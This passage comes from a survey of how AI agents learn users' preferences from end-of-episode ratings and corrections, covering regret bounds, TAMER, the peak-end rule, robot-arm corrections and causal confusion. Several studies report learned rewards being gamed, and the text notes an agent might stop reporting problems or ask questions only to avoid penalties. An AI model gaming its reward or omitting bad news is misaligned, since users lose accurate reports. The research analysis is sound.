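4. Run one episode, collect the label and update the data.

Over N episodes, the number of positive labels lost is, with high probability, at most

Õ( [H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2))]·√N + (H + S)HSA ).

Õ omits constants and logarithms, and S, A and H are defined as before. B is an upper limit on the length of w*, and so on how strongly the rater can feel. κ is the largest value of 1/μ′, so it measures how flat the logistic curve can get. It is at least 4 and can grow exponentially with B. The terms in S and A come mainly from learning how the environment works, and the term in κ, d and B comes from learning what the rater likes.

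The average loss again falls as 1/√N. An episode can lose at most one positive label, so even counting only the rater's term, the bound guarantees nothing until N exceeds κd⁷. For five features and the smallest possible κ, that threshold is 312,500 episodes. Real learners probably need far fewer, since this is a worst-case guarantee. In a small test by Chatterji and colleagues, an agent on a 10 × 15 grid got a positive label only if it spent the last three of 30 steps at or beside a goal. A standard learning method, simpler than the algorithm above, learned a good policy from those labels, using 30 episodes per update.

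The main algorithm may also be too slow to run, because step 3 searches over policies that can depend on the whole history. A practical version exists under stronger assumptions about the features, but its regret grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes.

The κ in the bound reflects how much a change in the user's total changes the probability of a thumbs-down. Under the logistic model, a user whose total is −6 gives a thumbs-down with probability 0.998. Fixing a fault worth 2 points lowers that probability only to 0.982, so the user's ratings barely change. At a total of −1, the same fix would lower it from 0.73 to 0.27. Ratings are therefore least informative when the agent does many things wrong or nearly everything right.

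Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, asked how much it helps to divide an episode into m equal segments and collect a thumb for each. If no step can score more than r_max in either direction, their regret bound contains the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m),

and they prove that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. With 40 steps and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000 for one thumb at the end and about 12 for a thumb after every ten steps. In simulations with 100-step episodes, regret rose explosively as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

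When the ratings were numerical totals instead of thumbs, dividing the episode made almost no difference. The learner gets more scores, but each covers fewer steps, and low regret requires only a good estimate of the episode's total. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, which replaces the table of states and actions with d features. In their analysis, cutting episodes at carefully chosen points gave no substantial advantage over using equal segments.

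A product could follow this advice by asking users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down every ten steps. But Efroni and colleagues warn that users may lose patience and become more negative as they are asked more often, which would change the opinions the ratings are meant to measure.

A finer scale is less intrusive. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extended the binary model to L rating levels:

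P(rating = i) = exp(wᵢ · φ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ).

Each level has its own weights, so there are L times as many numbers to learn, but regret still grows roughly as √N. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the environment and that past episodes varied the features in every direction. The second assumption rules out the problem in the table. (The model as written can never satisfy this assumption, because adding the same vector to every wᵢ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one level's weights at zero removes that obstacle.) A finer scale makes each equation more precise, but the table would still have no episode with a push and no rename.

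In tests on an 8 × 8 grid, the agent had to collect three coins, reach a goal and avoid a danger zone. It learned to do this within 6,000 episodes from simulated ratings on a four- or six-level scale. Replacing some of the ratings with random ones slowed the learning.

### Reasons that depend on earlier steps

A sum of fixed scores per step can't represent a user who accepts a push after approving it and objects to the same push otherwise. *Multiple-instance learning* offers a way to handle such cases. It covers data in which things come in bags and only the bag has a label. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treat an episode as a bag of steps and its rating as the label. Their model is

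G(episode) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), with hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

G is the rating, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and h is a hidden memory that the rule δ updates after every step. A neural network learns R, δ and the starting memory together from the totals alone. The network can score the same push differently depending on whether the user said "go ahead" earlier.

In four of the five test tasks, an agent moved around a plane towards a treasure zone, and the model saw only the agent's position and actions. In Timer, the agent lost a point for each step in the treasure zone until step 50 and earned a point for each step there afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slid from side to side. In Key, the agent earned points in the treasure zone only if it had first visited another zone, and in Charger it earned more there after a longer stay in a charging zone. The fifth task was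 a moon-landing game in which the craft had to spend 50 steps on the pad and then take off and hover.

The model that did best on average combined the memory with a direct view of the current step. On Key, its mean squared error for whole episodes was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for a model without memory. Another memory model predicted the episode totals slightly better, with an error of 0.36, but its error on individual steps was 0.010. That was ten times the combined model's error and hardly better than the 0.011 of the model without memory. A system can evidently predict a user's ratings well and still attribute them to the wrong steps.

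Agents trained on the best model's scores performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true scores, and they did better on Timer and the landing game. Early and colleagues also swapped labels between episodes. On all measures but one, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the best model did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect labels. But a program generated the labels, and they were numerical totals rather than thumbs up or down. Early and colleagues also limited the model's memory to two numbers because they knew two would be enough, whereas nobody knows how many a real user's reasons would require.

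### The best case, and why agents can't have it

Under ideal conditions, a few ratings are enough to find the cause. Suppose exactly one of d features is objectionable, the user clicks thumbs-down whenever it is present and never otherwise, and the agent can include or leave out any feature. Wang and colleagues list 24 features for coding sessions. The agent first runs an episode with 12 of them, and whether the user clicks shows which half contains the objectionable one. Further episodes cut the candidates to 6, 3, at most 2, and 1, for a total of five ratings. In general, the search takes log₂(d) ratings, rounded up, so a thousand features would take ten. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because n ratings can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities.

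Relaxing the conditions quickly raises the number of ratings needed. If the user may object to any combination of the d features, there are 2^d possibilities and the agent needs at least d ratings. If one rating in ten is wrong, each rating carries at most 0.53 bits, so finding a single objectionable feature among 24 takes at least about nine ratings.

A deployed agent can't run this search, mainly because the user chooses the tasks. The agent could vary the length of its summaries without much harm, but it shouldn't push code the user hasn't seen as an experiment. Some features are also hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A job that needs a new package often takes longer, and a longer job gives the agent more to summarize. And since users seldom rate anything, even five informative episodes could be months apart.

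A company usually has a log of past episodes with whatever ratings people happened to leave. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many episodes it takes to learn from such a log a policy whose total score is within ε of the best policy's. With one numerical label per episode, the number grows as H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode. Scores for every step would reduce it by a factor of H, which is 40 for a 40-step episode. The log must also contain the behaviour that the user would prefer. If the agent has never used a side branch, no amount of such data will show that the user would have been happy with one.

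A learner may need many more episodes if the rater gives a positive label only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that the number can then be on the order of 2^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, or about a trillion episodes for 40 steps. Almost every logged episode fails somewhere and receives the same negative label, whichever step was at fault. The halving search avoids this problem because it assumes a single fault and can leave out everything else.

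All these results also assume that the rater's weights stay the same, apart from random noise, and that the researchers fix the feature map in advance. One person's tastes may well change before they have rated a few hundred episodes. Pooling ratings from many users provides enough episodes, but the learner then estimates an average taste, so a user who welcomes pushes gets an agent trained on complaints from users who don't. If the feature map records a push but not its branch, more episodes can't reveal that the user objected to the branch.

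One rating gives very little information, even from a perfectly reliable user. If the user clicks thumbs-down only when an episode contains something they object to, their thumbs-down on the date-parsing episode rules out only one of the 32 combinations of objections, the one in which they object to none of the five features.

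## Experiments with people: ratings, corrections and questions

Calculations of how many ratings a learner needs rely on assumptions about how people turn their likes and dislikes into ratings. Researchers have studied this by having people train game-playing agents, push robot arms and choose between films. These tasks are far simpler than a 40-step coding job, and in most of them people gave feedback while the agent was still working.

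### Ratings given on the spot

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would rate action a in situation s, and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't plan further ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer's ratings already take later consequences into account. For example, a trainer who sees a Tetris piece land in a bad spot knows that it will cause trouble later and can press the disapproval key straight away.

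This leaves a much smaller credit-assignment problem. People take a moment to react, and a fast agent may act several more times before they press a key. TAMER therefore divides each rating among recent actions. An action that started t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it gets the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁,

where f is an assumed distribution of reaction times. The credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action, so the credits for all recent actions add up to 1.

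In Mountain Car, a game where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that all trainer reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the trainer pressed a key just as an action ended, that action got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

Tetris agents moved less than once per second, so trainers could rate each move separately. Nine people trained them, and by the third game their agents cleared 66 lines per game on average. One automatic method took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Others cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

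Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a neural network to predict ratings from the game screen. With 15 minutes of feedback, people could often train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling better than they played it themselves. The network learns by reducing the error

w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where h is the rating and w is the credit, calculated as in TAMER but with reaction times of 0.2 to 4 seconds. Warnell and colleagues point out that leaving out w would amount to assuming that every rating applied to everything the agent had done. A system that gives all 40 steps of an episode the same penalty makes that assumption for the episode.

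Neither method would work for the date-parsing episode, in which a step took 75 seconds on average. If the user clicked thumbs-down within four seconds of the final message, Deep TAMER would attribute the rating entirely to the summary. If the user first spent two minutes looking through the code, every step would fall outside the window and the agent would learn nothing. Knox and Stone's problems for future work include tasks in which the trainer can't judge behaviour soon after it happens.

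### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

In TAMER's model, the same action in the same situation gets the same rating, apart from noise. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ratings depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, using a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

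Participants recruited online were told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels such as scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

Each dog behaved as usual for two walks, but on the third they all took the detour, so everyone saw the same first step on that walk. People with a bad dog rated this step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 for people with an alright dog and −10.8 for people with a good dog. The ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

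MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read a rating as an estimate of the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, Q − V, is positive for any action that improves on the agent's usual behaviour, even if a better action exists. As the agent adopts the action, the advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why trainers praise an agent less as it learns. TAMER can wrongly treat the fading praise as a sign that the trainer thinks less of the action, and in a robot test this made it unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, instead uses each rating directly to make recent actions more or less likely.

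The dog experiment doesn't fit this theory perfectly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it a clearly negative rating. They had seen examples of all three behaviours beforehand, so they probably also compared the detour with the better route.

Still, the results support Jeon and colleagues' view that people rate an agent against what they expect of it, rather than against a fixed threshold. Suppose the date-parsing user had come to expect five pushes to the main branch per session. They might then give a thumbs-up to a session with only one push, and a system that took this as approval of pushes would be wrong. Ratings of an older, clumsier version of an agent can mislead for the same reason.

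Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, consider three things a trainer's rating might mean: how desirable the result is, whether the action matches the behaviour the trainer wants, or whether it improves on the agent's recent behaviour. They show that the COACH algorithm can settle on poor behaviour because it does not account for how heavily the task discounts later rewards, and they prove that a modified version converges under any of the three meanings. The proof assumes consistent feedback after every step, which is much more information than a single rating at the end of an episode provides.

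### How people remember a long experience

Someone who rates a whole episode has to rely on memory. According to the *peak-end rule* in psychology, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (2025) describes one of the founding experiments. In one trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in which the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, but less so. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one.

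*From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 study in which people recorded their feelings with a slider while watching short film clips and then rated each clip as a whole. Their feelings at the most extreme moment and in the final moments best predicted the overall rating. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that how long people waited before giving that rating made no difference.

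If users rated agents by averaging the peak and the end of an episode, some of their dislikes would often have no effect on the rating. Suppose a user's annoyance is −3 at the rename, −2 at the package, −8 at the push and −1 at the summary. The sum is −14, and the average of peak and end is −4.5. Without the rename and the package, the sum would improve to −9, but the peak-end average would still be −4.5. Even many such ratings would show that the user minds renames only if a rename was the worst or last event in some episode. Unwelcome news would also have a large influence on the rating, because it tends to come in the final message.

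The evidence for the peak–end rule is weaker for ordinary experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews the rule's limits and notes that the classic studies used intense episodes, such as ice water, endoscopy and labour pain. When people judged whole days, the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted their judgement, and they largely ignored how the day ended. The peak and end also had less influence when people gave their judgement weeks later. The length of an experience usually matters little, but *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026) allows that it may matter when it becomes a noticeable nuisance, as fifty minutes for one test could well be.

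The rule is also difficult to apply to agents because a user who leaves the agent to work and comes back after 50 minutes hasn't experienced the push at step 39. Their experience may consist of the wait, the summary and whatever they notice in the code afterwards. A log of which files and messages the user opened before rating the episode would therefore be useful evidence about what they objected to.

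### Learning from a push on a robot arm

A correction also shows which way the person wants the behaviour to change. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) studied a robot arm that carries a cup near a person who can push the arm. The robot plans its path using a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's angle and its distance from the table. It treats a push as evidence that its weights are wrong, whereas an ordinary compliant robot gives way and then returns to its old path.

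It first works out the path that the person seems to want, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. Then it compares the two paths:

θ_new = θ_old + α · [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)].

Here θ is the list of weights, and Φ adds up each feature along a path. If the pushed path has more of a feature, that feature's weight goes up. The rule follows from Bayes' rule with some approximations, and α is the variance of the prior around the robot's initial weights. A more confident prior has a smaller α, so each push changes the weights less.

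Ten people tried this robot and an ordinary compliant one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got paths closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the ordinary robot. But they didn't find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9), and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to switch to another mode.

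### Unintended learning

People rarely push a seven-jointed arm in exactly the direction they intend. Suppose someone presses the cup down towards the table and accidentally tilts it slightly, so that closeness to the table rises by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1. With α = 1, the robot adds 0.4 to the weight for closeness and 0.1 to the weight for tilt. It now carries the cup lower, as the person wanted, but also favours a tilted cup, so the person has to push again to correct the tilt.

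Losey and colleagues address this by changing only one weight per push, that of the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness still gains 0.4 and tilt gains nothing. They first tested this with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot on 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all weights at once, and on 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

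Twelve people then tried both versions on a real robot arm. In one task the robot's only mistake was carrying the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table compares learning one feature at a time with learning all of them at once.

| Measure | Only the height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | no significant difference | better |
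| Final error in cup angle | smaller | smaller |
| Final error in height | larger | smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |

Participants also felt that the one-at-a-time robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing, but they didn't push less or for a shorter time, and the paths the robot followed were about equally good overall. The result for height in the simpler task surprised Losey and colleagues. A possible explanation for this result is that some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, and in those cases the rule ignored height.

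When two features were wrong, the restriction worked well because people could correct them with separate pushes. It fails when someone means to change two things with one push, such as lowering and straightening the cup. The robot then discards part of the correction, and the person has to repeat it.

This problem is worse in software. If a user reverts everything after step 12, the push, the package and the rename all go from present to absent. Each feature changes by 1, so all three tie for the feature that changed most. Small, separate corrections, such as restoring the function's old name but keeping the package, would be much easier to learn from.

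These studies have other limitations. Losey and colleagues chose the goal and showed participants the desired path, so the tests measured how well people could convey someone else's goal. The robots also had only two or three features, all easy to understand, while an agent that works with files, messages and other people's code has many more.

### Corrections that belong together

The one-at-a-time rule interprets each push separately, which can mislead the robot even if the person makes no mistakes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place and squeezes or stretches the bag a little, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot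 that considers only the first push concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence under each candidate goal θ:

D(θ) = (weighted sum of the rewards of the paths after each push) − γ · (total effort).

They then compare this score with D*(θ), the best score anyone could have achieved with the same number of pushes if θ were the true goal:

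P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp[D(θ)] / exp[D*(θ)].

A goal is plausible if the person's pushes were close to the best way of teaching it, D*. Finding D* is slow because it involves choosing both when and how to push, but the robot can calculate it in advance for each candidate goal.

Nine people corrected the two robot arms in five trials each, and the robot had to identify the right goal among three candidates. It succeeded in 82.2% of cases when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, 53.3% when it compared only the final path with the original one, and 31.1% when it interpreted each push independently, which is about as often as by guessing. Fifteen other people took part in an online test with simulated robots. The sequence was clearly more informative than the final path when there were two robots, but about equally informative when there was only one, because people could then fix everything.

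Users of coding agents also give corrections in sequence. A user who writes "undo the push" and then "now push it to a side branch" objected to the destination, not to pushing itself. An agent that writes a memory note after the first message would wrongly record an objection to pushing, and might then hesitate to follow the second.

### When the true reason is not on the list

Choosing among features doesn't help if the person's reason isn't one of them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table. The push also moves its cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table.

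Their method relies on the fact that pushing takes effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down, while a mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower a cup and probably has another purpose. The robot calculates the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features in the same way, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for this arm. Suppose the actual push has a squared effort of 10. If the gentlest alternative has a squared effort of 9, β̂ is 3.5 and a known feature explains the push well. If the alternative's squared effort is only 3, β̂ falls to 0.5, and the person was probably correcting something else.

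From β̂ the robot estimates p, the probability that the push was about a feature it has, and scales its learning accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old − α · p · [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)].

The minus sign appears because the weights here measure costs instead of rewards. When p = 1, this is the ordinary rule, and when p = 0, the push leaves the weights unchanged.

To find out what values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each correct a given feature with a single push, then varied which features the robot's model included. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct. When the model lacked that feature, the pushes still changed the other features enough to teach the robot something false.

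Another group of 12 people then used the method on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method brought its behaviour significantly closer to the correct behaviour than the ordinary rule did. In the two where the robot had the feature, the results did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the method, but they didn't think the robot understood or completed the task better.

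A similar test might work for some corrections of coding agents. A user who reverts the agent's code probably isn't objecting to a long summary, since they could just ask for a shorter one. A thumbs-down doesn't allow this inference, because it takes the same click whatever the user disliked.

Even when the method works, it only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson. The robot still doesn't know that the person wanted more distance, so she may have to push it away again next time. Bobu and colleagues would like robots to identify the missing feature as well, but they warn that one correction is very little evidence given how many features could be missing.

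### Showing people what the system inferred

Asking the person may be easier. In *From Weights to Words*, people can edit the system's inferences after each choice. To find features worth asking about, a language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs. It condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films, and judges how the options compare on each. After each choice, the person sees the inferences for the three dimensions on which the options differ most.

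In the two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose, another could also confirm or remove each inference, and a third could adjust each inference on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then tested how well a model of each person predicted choices not used to fit it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

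| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding people's decisions to confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding people's adjustments on the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss for films is not. The largest improvement came from giving the system a short list of sensible features, before anyone had answered a question. People's answers helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. This is encouraging for a single thumbs-down, where there is almost no other evidence.

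The exception for films shows that people can agree with a plausible description of themselves even when it doesn't improve predictions. Those who confirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, but it predicted their choices no better than a model that ignored their answers. In the dilemma experiment, predictions were best when the answers got less weight than the live system had given them. A user's "yes, that was the reason" is good evidence, but a system shouldn't treat it as certain.

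These participants chose between two visible options and never rated an agent's work. After a thumbs-down, the inferences would have to be about features of a long episode that the user may not have looked at. A product could still show its three most likely guesses after the click. In the worked example, the push, the rename and the package have a combined probability of 0.80. But a list of possible complaints might persuade a user who objected only to the summary that the push was a problem too.

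### Whether to store a rule or ask

A system that has a guess about the objection can store a rule, do nothing or ask. Suppose that the right rule is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one costs L. If the system believes with probability p that the rule is right, storing it is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (1 + L).

After one thumbs-down, the posterior probability that the user objected to the push was 0.38. Whether the system should store a rule about pushes depends on L, the harm a wrong rule does divided by the good a right one does. If L = 1, the threshold for storing the rule is 0.5, so the system shouldn't store it. If L = 0.1, the threshold is 0.09, so it should. The break-even point is L = 0.61.

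L depends largely on how the system words the rule. "Never push" could leave finished work only on the agent's machine, so it needs much stronger evidence than a rule to ask before pushing to a shared branch. The threshold also applies to each rule separately. With L = 0.1, cautious rules about the rename (0.25) and the package (0.17) would also pass, while rules about the summary and the slowness (both 0.08) would fall just short.

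Now suppose that the system can ask "Did you mind the push?" and that the user answers correctly. For the rule about pushes alone, the answer is worth the smaller of p and (1 − p)L. With L = 1, the system would otherwise store nothing, so asking gives it a 0.38 chance of gaining 1. The question is worth asking if the harm from interrupting the user is less than 0.38. With L = 0.1, the system would otherwise store the rule at once, so the answer only prevents an expected loss of 0.062, and the harm must be less than that. These figures slightly understate the benefit, because the system would also learn something about the other candidates from a "no".

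Unreliable answers reduce the value of asking. If the user's answer is wrong one time in ten, the question is worth 0.28 instead of 0.38 with L = 1, and 0.018 instead of 0.062 with L = 0.1. The burden a question puts on the user is also hard to estimate from these experiments, because *From Weights to Words* paid its participants to answer, and a developer in the middle of a job may have less patience. Training has to account for that burden too, because if it penalizes only wrong guesses, an agent can do well by asking about everything. One product's model did learn to ask questions to avoid penalties.

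## Controlled experiments: how learners blame the wrong feature

Researchers seldom find out when a system learns the wrong lesson from a real user's feedback, because the record doesn't include the true reason for that feedback. In controlled experiments they know the true cause, and they often find causal confusion, in which the system relies on a feature that merely occurs alongside that cause.

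### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies programs that learn a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. In its example, a self-driving car's camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. When the program drives the car, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. A program trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to rely on the road and drives well.

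De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. The programs then needed many more demonstrations to do well, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra information made the program better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. The researchers also cite an earlier driving study in which a program given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

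Their remedy tests which inputs matter:

1. **List the candidates.** Each of the n inputs either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A graph G is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each input that matters.
2. **Train one network for all of them.** For each training example, the method draws a random G, blanks out the inputs marked zero and tells the network which ones it blanked. The network therefore learns a policy for every graph, π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where X ⊙ G means the inputs after blanking.
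3. **Intervene.** If an expert is available, the method finds situations in which the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there and scores each graph by how well it predicts the answers. Otherwise, it runs whole episodes with different graphs and records the total reward for each. A linear regression then estimates how much each input helps, and graphs with more helpful inputs get more trials.
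4. **Keep the most probable graph.**

The policy based on the light and the policy based on the pedestrian agree throughout the recordings. They disagree when a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, so that is a good situation to ask the expert about.

Running a few dozen episodes was enough to identify the true causes in both control tasks. A competing method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on one of them. Asking the expert also worked on these tasks, but not on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, and results got worse when de Haan and colleagues mathematically mixed the inputs.

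Step 3 is encouraging for end-of-episode ratings because the version without an expert uses only one total score per episode. But it works by letting the program try policies that may be bad, and each try returns a numerical score instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Copycats, and a dispute about the cause

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examines a common form of the problem, in which a program learns to repeat the expert's last action. A driver waiting at a red light keeps braking until the light turns green, then accelerates. A program that always repeats the previous action predicts this whole sequence correctly except for the switch from braking to accelerating, but on the road it would never set off.

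In six simulated movement tasks, the trained programs' actions were easier to predict from past actions than the expert's were. The programs that repeated themselves most also tended to perform worst, and some simulated animals never started moving. Wen and colleagues significantly improved performance by training the network to discard only the information about the previous action that isn't shared with the next one. Discarding all information about the previous action would be a poor remedy, since the right next action is often the same as the last.

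In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute that these failures are causal. They argue that a confounder has to be something the learner can't observe, and that the data in de Haan and colleagues' tests included every relevant variable. In their view, ordinary copying would have worked with enough recordings to cover every situation. They attribute the failures to *covariate shift*, meaning that the learner meets different situations in use from those in its training data. The learner's own actions cause the shift. For example, when a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it was just braking, so it keeps braking.

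Such mistakes can add up quickly. If a learner errs on a fraction ε of steps in familiar situations, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If an expert also labels the situations the learner gets into, the growth can be limited to Tε. With T = 40 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 16 and Tε is 0.4. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain copying did very well on standard benchmarks, which they considered too easy to show the problem.

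They concede that with an unobserved confounder, the failure would remain even with unlimited data. Ratings of agents probably often have such confounders. A release due in an hour, or a colleague who was told to expect the push, can affect the user's thumbs-down without appearing anywhere in the episode. Covariate shift would add to the problem, because an agent that changes its behaviour after a rating produces episodes unlike the ones the user rated.

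### When the learner gets judgments

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested learners that see which of two episodes a person prefers. The experiments used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. In place of a person, a program with the true reward function made 52,326 comparisons for each task. A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and a robot then trained to maximize it. The table compares that robot with one trained directly on the true reward.

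| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 against 3.4 | −42.7 against −5.6 | 10% against 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 against 124.0 | −27.4 against 128.9 | 60% against 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 against 10.3 | −47.2 against 248.4 | 1% against 97% |

The learned reward functions predicted preferences well, but on every task they gave the worse robot the higher score. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training episodes, fast joint movement occurred slightly more often with good results, so the learned reward gave speed a small bonus. The reaching robot spun much faster than any robot in the training data, which made the bonus large. An agent trained to shorten its summaries could likewise shorten them far more than any user had asked for and stop reporting problems.

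The error in the feeding task was not introduced deliberately. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes it. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Distractors.** Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching, and each additional distractor made it worse. It didn't help with feeding, because there the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which does matter.
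- **Noisy preferences.** Random errors and other departures from perfect judgment greatly reduced the robots' performance, while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.
- **Missing information.** When the reward learner couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view.
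- **Complex features.** More data and a larger network didn't teach the robot to scratch. Adding a ready-made input that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred improved performance drastically.

An agent can therefore have enough information to do a task well but too little to learn what the user wants. "Unrequested push" is also a complex feature because it combines a command, a branch and everything the user has allowed. A system that records this feature explicitly has a better chance of identifying it as the reason for a negative rating than one that must infer it from raw logs.

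Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied learners that have only a fixed set of recorded episodes, such as a company's old logs. In some of their six grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. In most recordings the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, so calm water accompanies success. A learner may conclude that the aim is to keep the water calm, which an agent can do by standing still anywhere.

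Their remedy picks the recorded episode whose rank would be most informative about the reward function, then collects comparisons until it can place that episode in a single ordered list. Placing an episode among 31 others takes about five comparisons, and its position implies how it compares with all 31. On the task with lava to avoid, the average score rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the standard deviation over five runs fell from 12.8 to 2.0. The ordinary method did well in some runs but learned the wrong goal in others, and the remedy made the wrong goal less common. The remedy had the best average on five tasks, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak, and every method did badly on the sixth. Chen and colleagues warn that the remedy may be sensitive to noisy preferences, since one wrong answer can misplace an episode relative to many others.

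### Long summaries and unrequested pushes

The same confusion could easily affect a coding agent. Suppose a user rates 100 episodes, gives a thumbs-down to each of the 20 with an unrequested push and has no objection to long summaries. The agent tends to write a long summary when it has pushed something:

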